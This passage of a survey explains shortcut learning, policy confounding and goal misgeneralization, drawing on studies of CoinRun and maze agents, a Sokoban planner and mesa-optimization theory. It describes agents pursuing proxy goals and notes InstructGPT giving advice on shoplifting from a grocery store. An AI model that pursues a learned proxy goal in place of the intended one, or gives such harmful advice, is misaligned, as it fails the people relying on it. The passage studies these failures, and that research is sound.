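This result requires λ to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. If λ stays constant, the shortcut stops growing once the network's confidence in it matches its reliability, which is 90% when λ is 0.1. The exceptions continue to change the weights. In simulations with 100 input values and a large enough λ, some neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, while a separate group kept the shortcut.

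LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed a simplified model of a single neuron that has already learned the shortcut. In this model, the XOR feature grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ).

The rate is about 0.40 when exceptions make up 10% of the examples, 0.09 when they make up 1%, and 0.014 when they make up 0.1%. Rare exceptions can therefore greatly delay learning the intended rule without preventing it, as a rare coin on the left delayed learning the better policy in the corridor.

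In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about SGD. They assume a network already contains one part for the shortcut and another for the core feature, and they treat each training example as a player that trains one part or the other. In their model, updates computed from all the data at once favour the shortcut, while updates from small batches favour the core feature. When they trained a network on coloured handwritten digits, it learned the colour first and the digit later, and smaller batches reduced its bias towards colour. The two theories may be compatible, because LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires very large batches, which have little of the randomness that Li and colleagues consider helpful.

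### Shortcuts in larger image networks

A network can use features that people cannot see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image software leave in photographs. These traces tend to vary with the subject of the photograph. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, photographs of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

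Stojnić and colleagues trained a standard network to name the objects in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They then trained simple classifiers on the network's internal representation. One identified an image's JPEG compression level, out of six, 37.3% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. Another identified the camera's manufacturer, out of nine, 23.8% of the time.

To find out where this sensitivity came from, the researchers made compression settings correlate with object categories. They randomly assigned each category one of 22 settings, then recompressed a chosen share of its images with that setting and the rest with random ones. As the share rose, the networks became more sensitive to compression. They also became less accurate on ordinary test images, but more accurate on test images with the same correlation. The camera's manufacturer even became easier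 to identify from the networks' representations, although the experiment had not linked manufacturers to categories.

The naturally occurring association between compression and category is much weaker: on a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.047 in the smaller version of ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger one. Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to compression traces, but the two versions also differ in size, so this comparison alone does not show that the stronger association was the cause.

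The harm was modest in ordinary use. Stojnić and colleagues classified images by comparing them with similar ones, and gave some of the comparison images the same compression as the test image. Accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points depending on whether those images came from the right category or the wrong ones. Training with blurred, recoloured and greyscale images cut the difference to 1.4 points. It also raised accuracy on sketches of the same objects from 26.4% to 30.0%, but reduced reliance on camera traces may not explain all of that gain, because such training also discourages reliance on colour and fine texture.

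Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for the part of a network responsible for a shortcut. In one experiment, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of small photographs from ten categories. In the clean data, the digit was random. In the skewed data, it matched the photograph's category in 127 of every 128 images and was random in the rest. When tested on clean images, a VGG-11 network misclassified 7.2% of them after clean training and 52.4% after skewed training. The error rate was 26.3% when the digit matched in only 15 of every 16 training images.

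Tsoy and Konstantinov then divided each network into six blocks of layers, and trained some blocks on clean images and others on skewed ones. They measured two effects on the error rate:

- Spurious feature encoding is the extra error that arises because earlier blocks learned from skewed images and pass the shortcut on to later blocks.
- Core feature forgetting is the extra error that remains when earlier blocks learn from skewed images but later blocks learn from clean ones.

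In general, shallower blocks, which are closer to the input, did most of the encoding and deeper blocks did most of the forgetting, though no single block accounted for all of either effect. When the shortcut was common, the last block accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting, depending on the network and the dataset.

"Shallow" is a loose description, however. VGG-11 did 72% of its encoding of the digits in the fourth of its six blocks. In a set of portraits where the shortcut linked gender and hair colour, most of the encoding took place in the fifth block. A designer cannot assume that shortcuts always enter at the same depth.

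VGG-11's error rate would have been about 18% instead of 52.4% if its last block alone had learned from clean images, so the earlier blocks must still have carried much of the information that the intended rule needs. They may have learned it earlier, when these networks trained on ordinary photographs.

### Habits that create their own correlations

In all these cases, the misleading relation was already in the data, but an agent that learns by acting can also create one. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding.

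In one environment, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze, then has to travel to the far end and enter the goal of the same colour. The reward is 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong goal, and −0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the colour. Suppose it learns to always take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so the agent can forget the signal without losing any reward.

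To break this habit, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. They first tested PPO, a common training method that learns only from the current policy's experience. The PPO agents at first improved in both the original maze and the icy one, but their performance in the icy maze declined as they settled on particular paths.

Suau and colleagues also swapped the colour of the signal in a policy's observations and left everything else unchanged. Early in training, the swap strongly affected the agent's actions near the end of the maze. Later it had almost no effect there, although it still mattered at the start, where the agent chose its path.

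Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from stored experience of earlier policies, performed optimally in both mazes when they stored 100,000 steps. When they stored only 10,000, their performance in the icy maze declined too. The performance of PPO agents did not decline when random actions replaced 20% of their own.

Suau and colleagues also define when an agent can safely ignore some variables. A set of variables is Markov if it is enough to predict the reward and the set's own next values in every state, whatever the agent does. It is π-Markov if it is enough to predict them in the states the policy π visits and for the actions π takes. In the maze, the signal and the location together are Markov. Under the habit, the location alone is π-Markov after the first step.

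Forgetting the signal therefore resembles specialization under the constraint that the agent stays on its usual paths, except that the agent's own behaviour keeps this constraint true. An agent that reaches the green goal by habit always earns 1, but if something else put it there, the signal may have been purple. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a policy lets the agent drop a variable it would otherwise need, the resulting representation depends on a correlation of this kind.

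A follow-up paper examines how the method of updating the policy affects these habits. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, compares two ways to decide how strongly to reinforce an action. One uses its value Q, the return that the agent can expect after taking it. The other uses its advantage A, which subtracts the average value V of all the states that look the same to the agent:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(φ(s)),

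where φ(s) is the part of the state s that the agent represents. Suau shows that this equals

(1 − p) × (Q(s, a) − Q′),

where p is how often this state and action occur among all those that look the same, and Q′ is the average value of the others. A common case therefore gets less weight than a rare one.

For example, an agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other. It always starts near the key, so it usually has the key by the time it reaches the door. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without. The table gives the advantage of moving right, towards the door, for an agent that is next to the door and represents only its own location.

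| Probability of choosing the best action | Probability of having the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The value of moving right is always 1 when the agent has the key and 0 when it doesn't. Training on values therefore keeps reinforcing the move with the key but does nothing to discourage it without the key. Training on advantages strongly discourages moving right without the key, but examples of this almost disappear from the training data as the agent improves, so those examples have to affect the policy early.

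In three small environments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well on and off their usual paths, while agents trained on values did badly off them. The PPO agents in the earlier paper also used advantages by default, but they failed. Suau suggests that this was because a common extra step, which rescales the advantages in each batch, cancelled the effect of using them. Agents trained with this step also failed in the new tests. Suau designed the environments to produce habits that fail off the usual paths, and does not claim that advantages prevent such habits in general.

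### Which replacements are safe and which ones learning prefers

The theory of specialization gives the conditions under which one rule can safely replace another, but does not predict which rule a network will learn. Conditional equivalence works in both directions, so as long as stars and moons appear in their usual places, a designer could replace a rule based on shape with one based on location, or the reverse.

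Hermann and colleagues' results count against explaining the preference by assuming that learning, like an optimizing compiler, chooses the rule that takes the least computation. Multiplying a feature by 64 made their networks rely on it more, though it did not reduce the computation needed to use it. The networks also relied on the less accurate feature even though this somewhat worsened their performance on ordinary data. A correct specializer would never replace the more accurate rule with the less accurate one, because the two already disagree on the data it has.

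Knowing that a network prefers a replacement feature also doesn't let us determine whether relying on that feature is safe. The preference depends on the training data, the network and the training method, while safety depends on where people use the network afterwards. If photographers continue to use long lenses for football, a network that relies on traces of the lens may keep working for years.

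In the original maze, any agent that kept to separate paths for the two colours could safely forget the signal. PPO's agents came to ignore it, but DQN's agents with a large store of experience still chose the right goal after slipping in the icy maze, long after they had learned an optimal policy. The definition of a π-Markov representation explains why forgetting was safe, but it does not predict which agents would forget.

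Neither theory can therefore be derived from the other, but they could be used together. A researcher could list the relations that held throughout training, work out which replacements each one allows, and measure how easily the network learns each replacement. The researcher would then predict that the network relies on the easiest replacements and fails when the relations behind them no longer hold. The replacements would have to include proxy goals, since a network can learn to go to a coin's usual location instead of to the coin.

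The experiments with planted compression settings and handwritten digits support this kind of prediction, but the researchers knew which relation to look for. Ordinary data contains far more relations than anyone has listed, and people can't see some of them, such as the traces a camera leaves in an image.

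## Goal misgeneralization explained as a fixed goal

An image classifier that relies on a shortcut gives a wrong label, but an agent that relies on one may act skilfully for a whole episode and still end up in the wrong place. One simple explanation for such goal misgeneralization, based on specialization, is that training fixed the agent's goal but left its skills able to respond to new situations. Whether this explanation works depends partly on what counts as a goal.

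### Three definitions

Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training the intended objective, and the reward that an agent seems to pursue in use its behavioral objective. To decide whether an agent is pursuing anything at all, they use a method from *Agents and Devices* (2018) that compares two explanations of the same behaviour. One treats the system as an agent that chooses actions to serve a goal R. The other treats it as a device d, which follows a fixed rule from observations to actions. Each explanation gives a probability to a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode:

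P_agent(τ) = sum over all goals R of P(τ | R) × prior(R)

P_device(τ) = sum over all devices d of P(τ | d) × prior(d).

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and its trajectories there have, on average, a higher P_agent than P_device.

Suppose something walks ten steps directly to one of 400 squares, and the destination determines every step. If it is an agent, and every square is equally likely to be its goal, the walk has a probability of 1/400. If it is a device with a separate rule for each square, and each rule is equally likely to be any of four moves, the walk has a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The goal is the better explanation because one choice accounts for all ten moves.

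Langosco and colleagues tested the method on paths they generated in a 20-by-20 grid. When the paths led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. When the paths were mostly random, the probability was 0.07. However, sensible priors are hard to choose, and the sums soon become too large to compute. For their video-game experiments, the researchers instead proposed a goal that seemed to fit each agent's behaviour.

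*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues, gives a definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. The paper calls a model capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, makes it perform the task well. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, a model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The model does not have to represent either goal internally.

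In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals, U and Ũ, if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. The goals diverge substantially if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U. For example, an engineer might label code as correct or incorrect and make no mistakes during training. The goals "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" then have the same optimal policies, but they diverge on code whose errors are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

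They prove a lemma about training procedures that could return any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, such a procedure may return an agent that goal misgeneralizes, because an agent that always pursues Ũ is optimal for U during training, so the procedure could return it.

The lemma shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, not that it is likely. It also requires exact ambiguity, so it would not apply if even a single coin were misplaced in training. The argument of Abdel Sadek and colleagues covers such cases because it allows training to stop slightly short of the best score.

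### Broken skills and wrong rewards

An example from Shah and colleagues shows the difference between goal misgeneralization and capability failure. An agent in a simulated landscape had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, there was often a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

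When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they left the view alone but replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as well as before and followed the anti-expert from penalty to penalty. Because it could still navigate and follow its partner, it did far worse than an agent moving at random.

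A wrongly specified reward is a separate problem. An agent that exploits a bad reward scores well on it, whereas an agent that has misgeneralized scores badly on its training reward in the new situation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies rewards that partly express people's beliefs about how to reach their goals. A designer who gave points for picking up keys, when only the contents of the chests mattered, would be treating a means as an end. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right and the learner makes that mistake.

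It can be hard to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal from a correct reward or the reward itself was wrong. InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that its training had included few harmful questions, so "be informative" and "be informative when it does no harm" had nearly always led to the same answers. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred harmful answers, in which case the reward was wrong.

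### A planner with its goal fixed

We can write a general program for getting around as plan(goal, layout, state). It takes a target, the arrangement of walls and obstacles, and the agent's current situation, and works out the next move. The games in these experiments generate a new layout for each level, so a successful policy has to keep the layout as a dynamic input. If the goal is always g₀, however, it can become static:

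policy(layout, state) = plan(g₀, layout, state).

If the goal then moves to g₁, the policy still finds a good route to g₀. The table shows what would happen if training fixed everything that stayed constant and nothing else.

| Varied in training | Response to a new layout | Response to a new goal location |
|---|---|---|
| Layout only | Copes | Travels skilfully to the old goal |
| Goal location only | Breaks down | Copes |
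| Both | Copes | Copes |
| Neither | Breaks down | Repeats the old route |

The first row describes goal misgeneralization. It also accounts for the two conditions that Langosco and colleagues consider necessary. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy goal must match the intended goal in training but not in deployment. The behavior in the last row looks similar until the walls move, because a memorized route also leads to the old goal.

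Shah and colleagues come close to the specialization account. They describe a hypothetical assistant that schedules someone's social life and learns, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book restaurants. It keeps booking them during the pandemic, when the person wants video calls. They observe that a learned goal may depend on any feature that was "fixed" during training, and that their framework does not predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another. The specialization account improves on theirs only if it can sometimes predict this.

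### When a location stays fixed

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 generated levels, always with a coin worth 10 points next to a wall at the right-hand end. After the researchers moved the coin, the agents usually ran skilfully past it. The account predicts this behaviour because the layouts varied during training and the coin's location did not.

This account predicts the details less well. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so the researchers calculated how often their agents would have touched an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed a visible coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin must have influenced them a little. A policy with a completely fixed goal would have missed both equally often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm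 and a network with memory, and their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. The account is consistent with both results because it implies only that training did not favour a useful response to a misplaced coin.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing so more often reduced it further. The account explains the direction of this effect but not its size. For a specializer, one exception is enough to make an input dynamic, whereas in training, rare exceptions have a gradual effect that depends on the method. For instance, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found less goal misgeneralization with methods that aim to limit worst-case regret.

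Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents ignored it and went to the corner, as the account predicts. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, and enlarged this region in steps. As the region grew, the agents generalized better, but they kept using location as a proxy until it was quite large. By contrast, the CoinRun agent trained with coins in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. In both games, the goal's exact location varied while its general area stayed fixed. The account permits an agent to rely on the general area, but it doesn't explain why the maze agents did so and the CoinRun agent did not.

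### When a condition stays fixed

In Keys and Chests, the agent explores a maze, picks up keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. The test levels reversed that ratio, which made half of the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests.

Here the constant was the shortage of keys, not a target location, so there was always a chest for every key. A general program would check whether any chests remained before fetching another key, but during a shortage that check always succeeds, so a specializer could remove it. The account therefore predicts that the agent will collect surplus keys. It does not explain why the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

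The agent that followed the anti-expert fits the account well. In training, any partner present took the correct route, so following the partner gave the same result as working out the order. The agent could observe its own past rewards, but it had presumably never needed to use penalties to judge a partner.

Another experiment by Shah and colleagues had a less clear result. An agent earned a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed them all, after which shields were useless. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, but fewer shields than it would have if its assumption that monsters were present had been completely fixed. Training on 100-step episodes,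 which included periods without monsters, removed the problem.

The fixed condition can also depend on the agent's own lack of skill. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping trees in a world where trees grow back more slowly when few remain, and let it keep learning indefinitely. While the agent was clumsy, trees were plentiful and faster chopping was always better. Once it became skilful, it cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned restraint. Unlike the agents with bad habits in the coloured maze, whose behaviour kept their assumption true, this agent made its assumption false by getting better at chopping.

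In the last of these cases, no one adjusted the system's weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of arithmetic. Each example had two unknown values, which the model had to ask for before it answered. On new problems with one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for their values. But it also tended to ask a question when a problem had no unknowns. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and then correctly answered 8.

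Three programs would reproduce the examples in the prompt:

1. While a value is missing, ask for one. Then answer.
2. Ask for a value, ask for another, then answer.
3. Ask for a value. While one is still missing, ask for another. Then answer.

The first is the general program. A specializer would produce the second by unrolling the loop with the number of unknowns fixed at two, and that program would ask the wrong number of questions on any problem without exactly two unknowns. Gopher behaved like the third, which assumes only that at least one value is missing. Both assumptions held in every example. Someone who knew only that the examples all had two unknowns could have used the account to predict the second program, which would have been wrong.

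### When several replacements are available

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested them in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting cases where they had to pass through the line to reach it. In training, "go to whatever is yellow" and "go to the line" led to the same behaviour. The fixed-goal account is consistent with either goal and does not predict that the agents would follow colour.

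In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) looked for the reason by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They first found that the software in the original test shrank each image before the agent received it, which made lines invisible about half of the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they corrected this flaw, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

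An agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel could therefore recognize a green line but not a red one. An apparent preference for shape was often a preference for one colour channel, and which channel an agent used could depend on the random seed alone. This explanation is incomplete, since an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. Still, as with the taxi networks, factors that were the same for every agent cannot explain why agents with different seeds behaved differently.

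In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, however, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring and found that shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did.

Different parts of one system can learn different replacements for the intended goal. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's estimates for 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. When the researchers made the final wall passable, the critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

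The coin, the wall and the right-hand end always appeared together in training, so the fixed-goal account is consistent with any of them being the goal. It does not predict that the actor would learn to move right while the critic learned to value the wall. Because the two learned different things, it is also misleading to say that training fixed a single goal in the system.

### Whether the goal is in the policy or the description

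In each case above, someone decided which fixed input to call the goal. Partial evaluation does not distinguish goals from other inputs, and the exponent in power(n, x) is simply an input. We could describe the CoinRun agent either as a planner whose goal is fixed at the right-hand end or as a planner that still has the coin as its goal but relies on an outdated map. The second description seems to fit at least as well, because moving the coin, like moving the commuter's office, leaves the reward rule unchanged.

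Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the difficulty is. They define a planner p as a function that turns a reward R into a policy, and prove that for any policy π and any reward R there is a planner with p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever the reward. An agent that always goes right could therefore be:

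- a rational agent that values being on the right,
- a perfectly irrational agent that hates being on the right and always chooses what it likes least, or
- an agent whose planner ignores rewards altogether.

Choosing the simplest description does not solve the problem, because reversing both the planner and the reward barely lengthens a description, and the degenerate pairs can be about as short as any pair that fits the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs extra assumptions that observation cannot supply. They were writing about human preferences, but the theorem applies to any policy.

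In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) add that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They argue that measures of goal-directedness reflect only how well a formal model fits a system, and so cannot be objective.

The best reply starts with experiments that change one thing at a time. Langosco and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning lets them define goals and capabilities separately, because the reward function and the environment's dynamics are separate parts of the task. A maze agent finds its way around walls it has never seen, but it does not change its destination when the cheese moves. The policy responds differently to changes in the walls and in the cheese's position, whatever we call those two inputs.

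Many of the rival descriptions also lead to the same prediction. The agent that values moving right and the irrational agent that hates moving right take the same action in every situation. Which description is correct matters to someone who wants to satisfy the agent's preferences, but not to an engineer who only needs to predict where the agent will go.

That engineer does need a description that extends to untested situations, and a goal can provide one. Brown and Young tested their agents on 276 pairs of objects, although each agent had trained with only one object in the maze at a time. They used three quarters of the data to score the 24 objects for each agent. For 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that how detailed the description should be is also partly an empirical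 question, because a description in terms of colour channels explained choices that "prefers yellow" did not.

The outdated-map explanation is harder to dismiss. An agent that could correct its map should have turned back when it saw the coin elsewhere, and this agent usually did not. But if nothing the agent sees can correct the map, then "wrong goal" and "wrong map" describe the same policy.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right to get cheese, and slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls to 0.1, going right succeeds with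 probability 0.3. A mouse that learns of the change and switches to the left meets this definition.

A policy that has stopped learning generally fails this test, so Kenton and colleagues would not usually call it an agent. They would apply the term to the whole training process, which would have produced a different policy in a different environment. In CoinRun, that process had the right goal, since training with coins in other places produces policies that fetch them. This policy came from training in which the coin never moved.

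This reply saves the account but limits what it can claim. The division into goal and skill comes from the task's designer, not from specialization. Given that division, researchers can find out which changes a policy responds to. Without it, there may be no right answer. Langosco and colleagues describe the choice of the yellow gem as goal misgeneralization only by assuming that the designer wanted lines.

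### Search and represented goals

Even if we call g₀ the goal, a residual program need not contain anything that represents it. A specializer might keep the whole planner and insert g₀, just as one residual program for fifth powers kept the general power function and a visible 5. It might instead compute so much in advance that only rules such as "jump over gaps and keep right" remain, and the two programs could still behave identically.

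In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. The definition depends on the system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective.

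Their example of a mismatched objective is an agent trained to reach doors that all happen to be red. In a place with blue doors and other red objects, it might skilfully go to the red objects. This is goal misgeneralization whether the agent plans its route or follows rules of thumb. Langosco and colleagues likewise say their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

Hubinger and colleagues consider when training would leave a search in the learned policy. A penalty on computing time favours doing the work in advance, as specialization does, while a penalty on program length favours a search, because it is often shorter than a list of the answers it would find. If a maze is long enough, a program that solves any maze may be shorter than the list of turns for that one. Training could then produce a general maze solver even though the layout never changed, contrary to the table above.

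They also offer a simple model of the effect of variety. Suppose an environment has N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Training can do a total amount of optimization P, measured by how many times it can halve the set of candidate policies. Producing a network that can do an amount x for itself in each situation costs f(x), and training spreads the rest over all N situations. Each situation then receives

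(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If f(x) is x², for example, this is highest when x = N/2, as long as P is large enough. More variety therefore favours more search during use. By the same reasoning, varied layouts would favour a policy that still searches for routes, but if the goal never varied, training would not favour keeping the ability to pursue different goals. The result would be a planner with a fixed goal. However, the model rests on rough assumptions and does not show that the CoinRun or maze agents were planners.

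*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with separate models of the world and of the reward. A better model of the world would probably reduce capability failures. But if the policy's model of the reward were biased, a better model of the world could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the policy would plan more competently for the wrong goal.

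A represented goal may also be easier to correct. Shah and colleagues describe a flight-booking assistant that scores flights by price, number of stops and whether they fly at night, and picks the highest-scoring one. From a few past choices, it wrongly learns that its user likes expensive night flights. Someone could correct it by changing the weights it gives to price and night flights. A policy that consists only of rules for moving right has no such weights to change. Watching a policy play would not reveal whether it has them.

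## What trained networks keep, and how training history matters

Researchers can test whether training acts as exact specialization by looking inside a network for a represented goal. Once a specializer has fixed the exponent at 3, the resulting cubing program has no exponent that anyone could change to 4. If training removed an agent's goal in the same way, the network would contain no representation of the goal's current location, or none that could change what the agent does.

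### Inside a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues ran the agent in new mazes and kept 5,239 in which the cheese was outside this block and the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner separated. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes and headed for the corner in many of the others.

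Mini and colleagues used three distances in each maze to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the walking distance from the fork to the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was shorter. Straight-line distance seemed to matter even among mazes with the same walking distance, although only walking distance affects how soon the agent can collect its reward.

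The researchers then looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. About halfway through, the network's state consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, the highest values appeared where the cheese was.

To test whether the network used these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with values from a different maze. The agent's preferred action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. A second test, averaged over every square in 30 mazes, gave a weaker result than they expected. Action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the cheese's position in the other maze was random, and by 0.88% when it was the same.

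The researchers could also partly control the agent through these channels. When they set a single number in one channel to 5.5, the agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

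In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's state with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. The agent then often behaved as if there were no cheese. Adding a similar pattern made the corner more attractive to the agent. Both changes still worked when applied together, which suggests that the cheese and the corner influence the agent partly independently.

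The network therefore keeps usable information about the cheese's position. But this is not a fair test of exact specialization, because the cheese moved within the block during training. Even a specializer would have had to keep the cheese's position as a dynamic input, and could have fixed only the fact that the cheese was in the block. The network is also convolutional, so a channel that detects cheese in the corner can detect it elsewhere without further training.

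Agents trained with the cheese always in one square, or always in a 2-by-2 block, provide a fairer test. As the fixed-goal account predicts, neither agent pursued cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 block. However, the channel analysis covered only the agent trained on the larger block, so we do not know whether the other two networks also tracked the cheese without using that information.

### Whether an ambiguous reward explains the behaviour

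A member of the team that studied the maze network objected to the explanation that several goals earn the same reward in training and the network learns the easiest one.

That explanation works if the cheese is always in one square. But when the cheese can be anywhere in a 5-by-5 block, an agent that goes to the corner often misses it. If ease of learning only broke ties between goals that earned the highest reward, training should have produced an agent that always went to the cheese. Instead, the agent pursued the cheese in some situations and the corner in others, although going to the corner did not earn full reward even in training.

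One reader doubted that anyone holds the view being criticized. The reader argued that if ease of learning only broke ties, training would nearly always produce networks that memorized their training data.

The objection shows that "go to the corner" can't be everything the network learned. But two complete policies could still earn almost the same reward. For example, a policy that heads for the top right and goes to any cheese it comes close to could do very well in training, where the cheese was never far from the corner. In new mazes, it would find cheese near its route and miss the rest, which is roughly what the agent did.

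A specializer might produce a similar policy. Given only that the cheese was in the block, it could fix the general direction of the journey, but the last part would still have to depend on the cheese's exact position.

This explanation comes after the fact and does not fit perfectly. The mazes have no loops, so two neighbouring squares in the block can be at the ends of very different routes. A correct program would sometimes have to check the cheese's position long before reaching the block. The explanation also does not account for why the agent responds to straight-line distance as well as walking distance.

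### A planner that nobody programmed

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game from reward, without a built-in model of the game or a planning algorithm. Every training level had four boxes and four targets. The agent's network has a memory laid out like the board and updates this memory three times before each move.

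Bush and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal state. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, if it ever did. Another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Both were much more accurate than probes given only the board. Together, the two probes' predictions mapped the agent's upcoming movements and box pushes.

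To test whether the agent used this map, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the memory to mark the short route as unused and point the agent towards the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on which layer they edited. In similar levels with two routes for a box, the edits succeeded in 56% to 81% of trials. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most 34%.

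The plans became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving. Bush and colleagues also give examples in which the agent formed workable plans for five or six boxes, or changed its plan after a new wall blocked a route. The agent also formed plans for boards on which it was not present.

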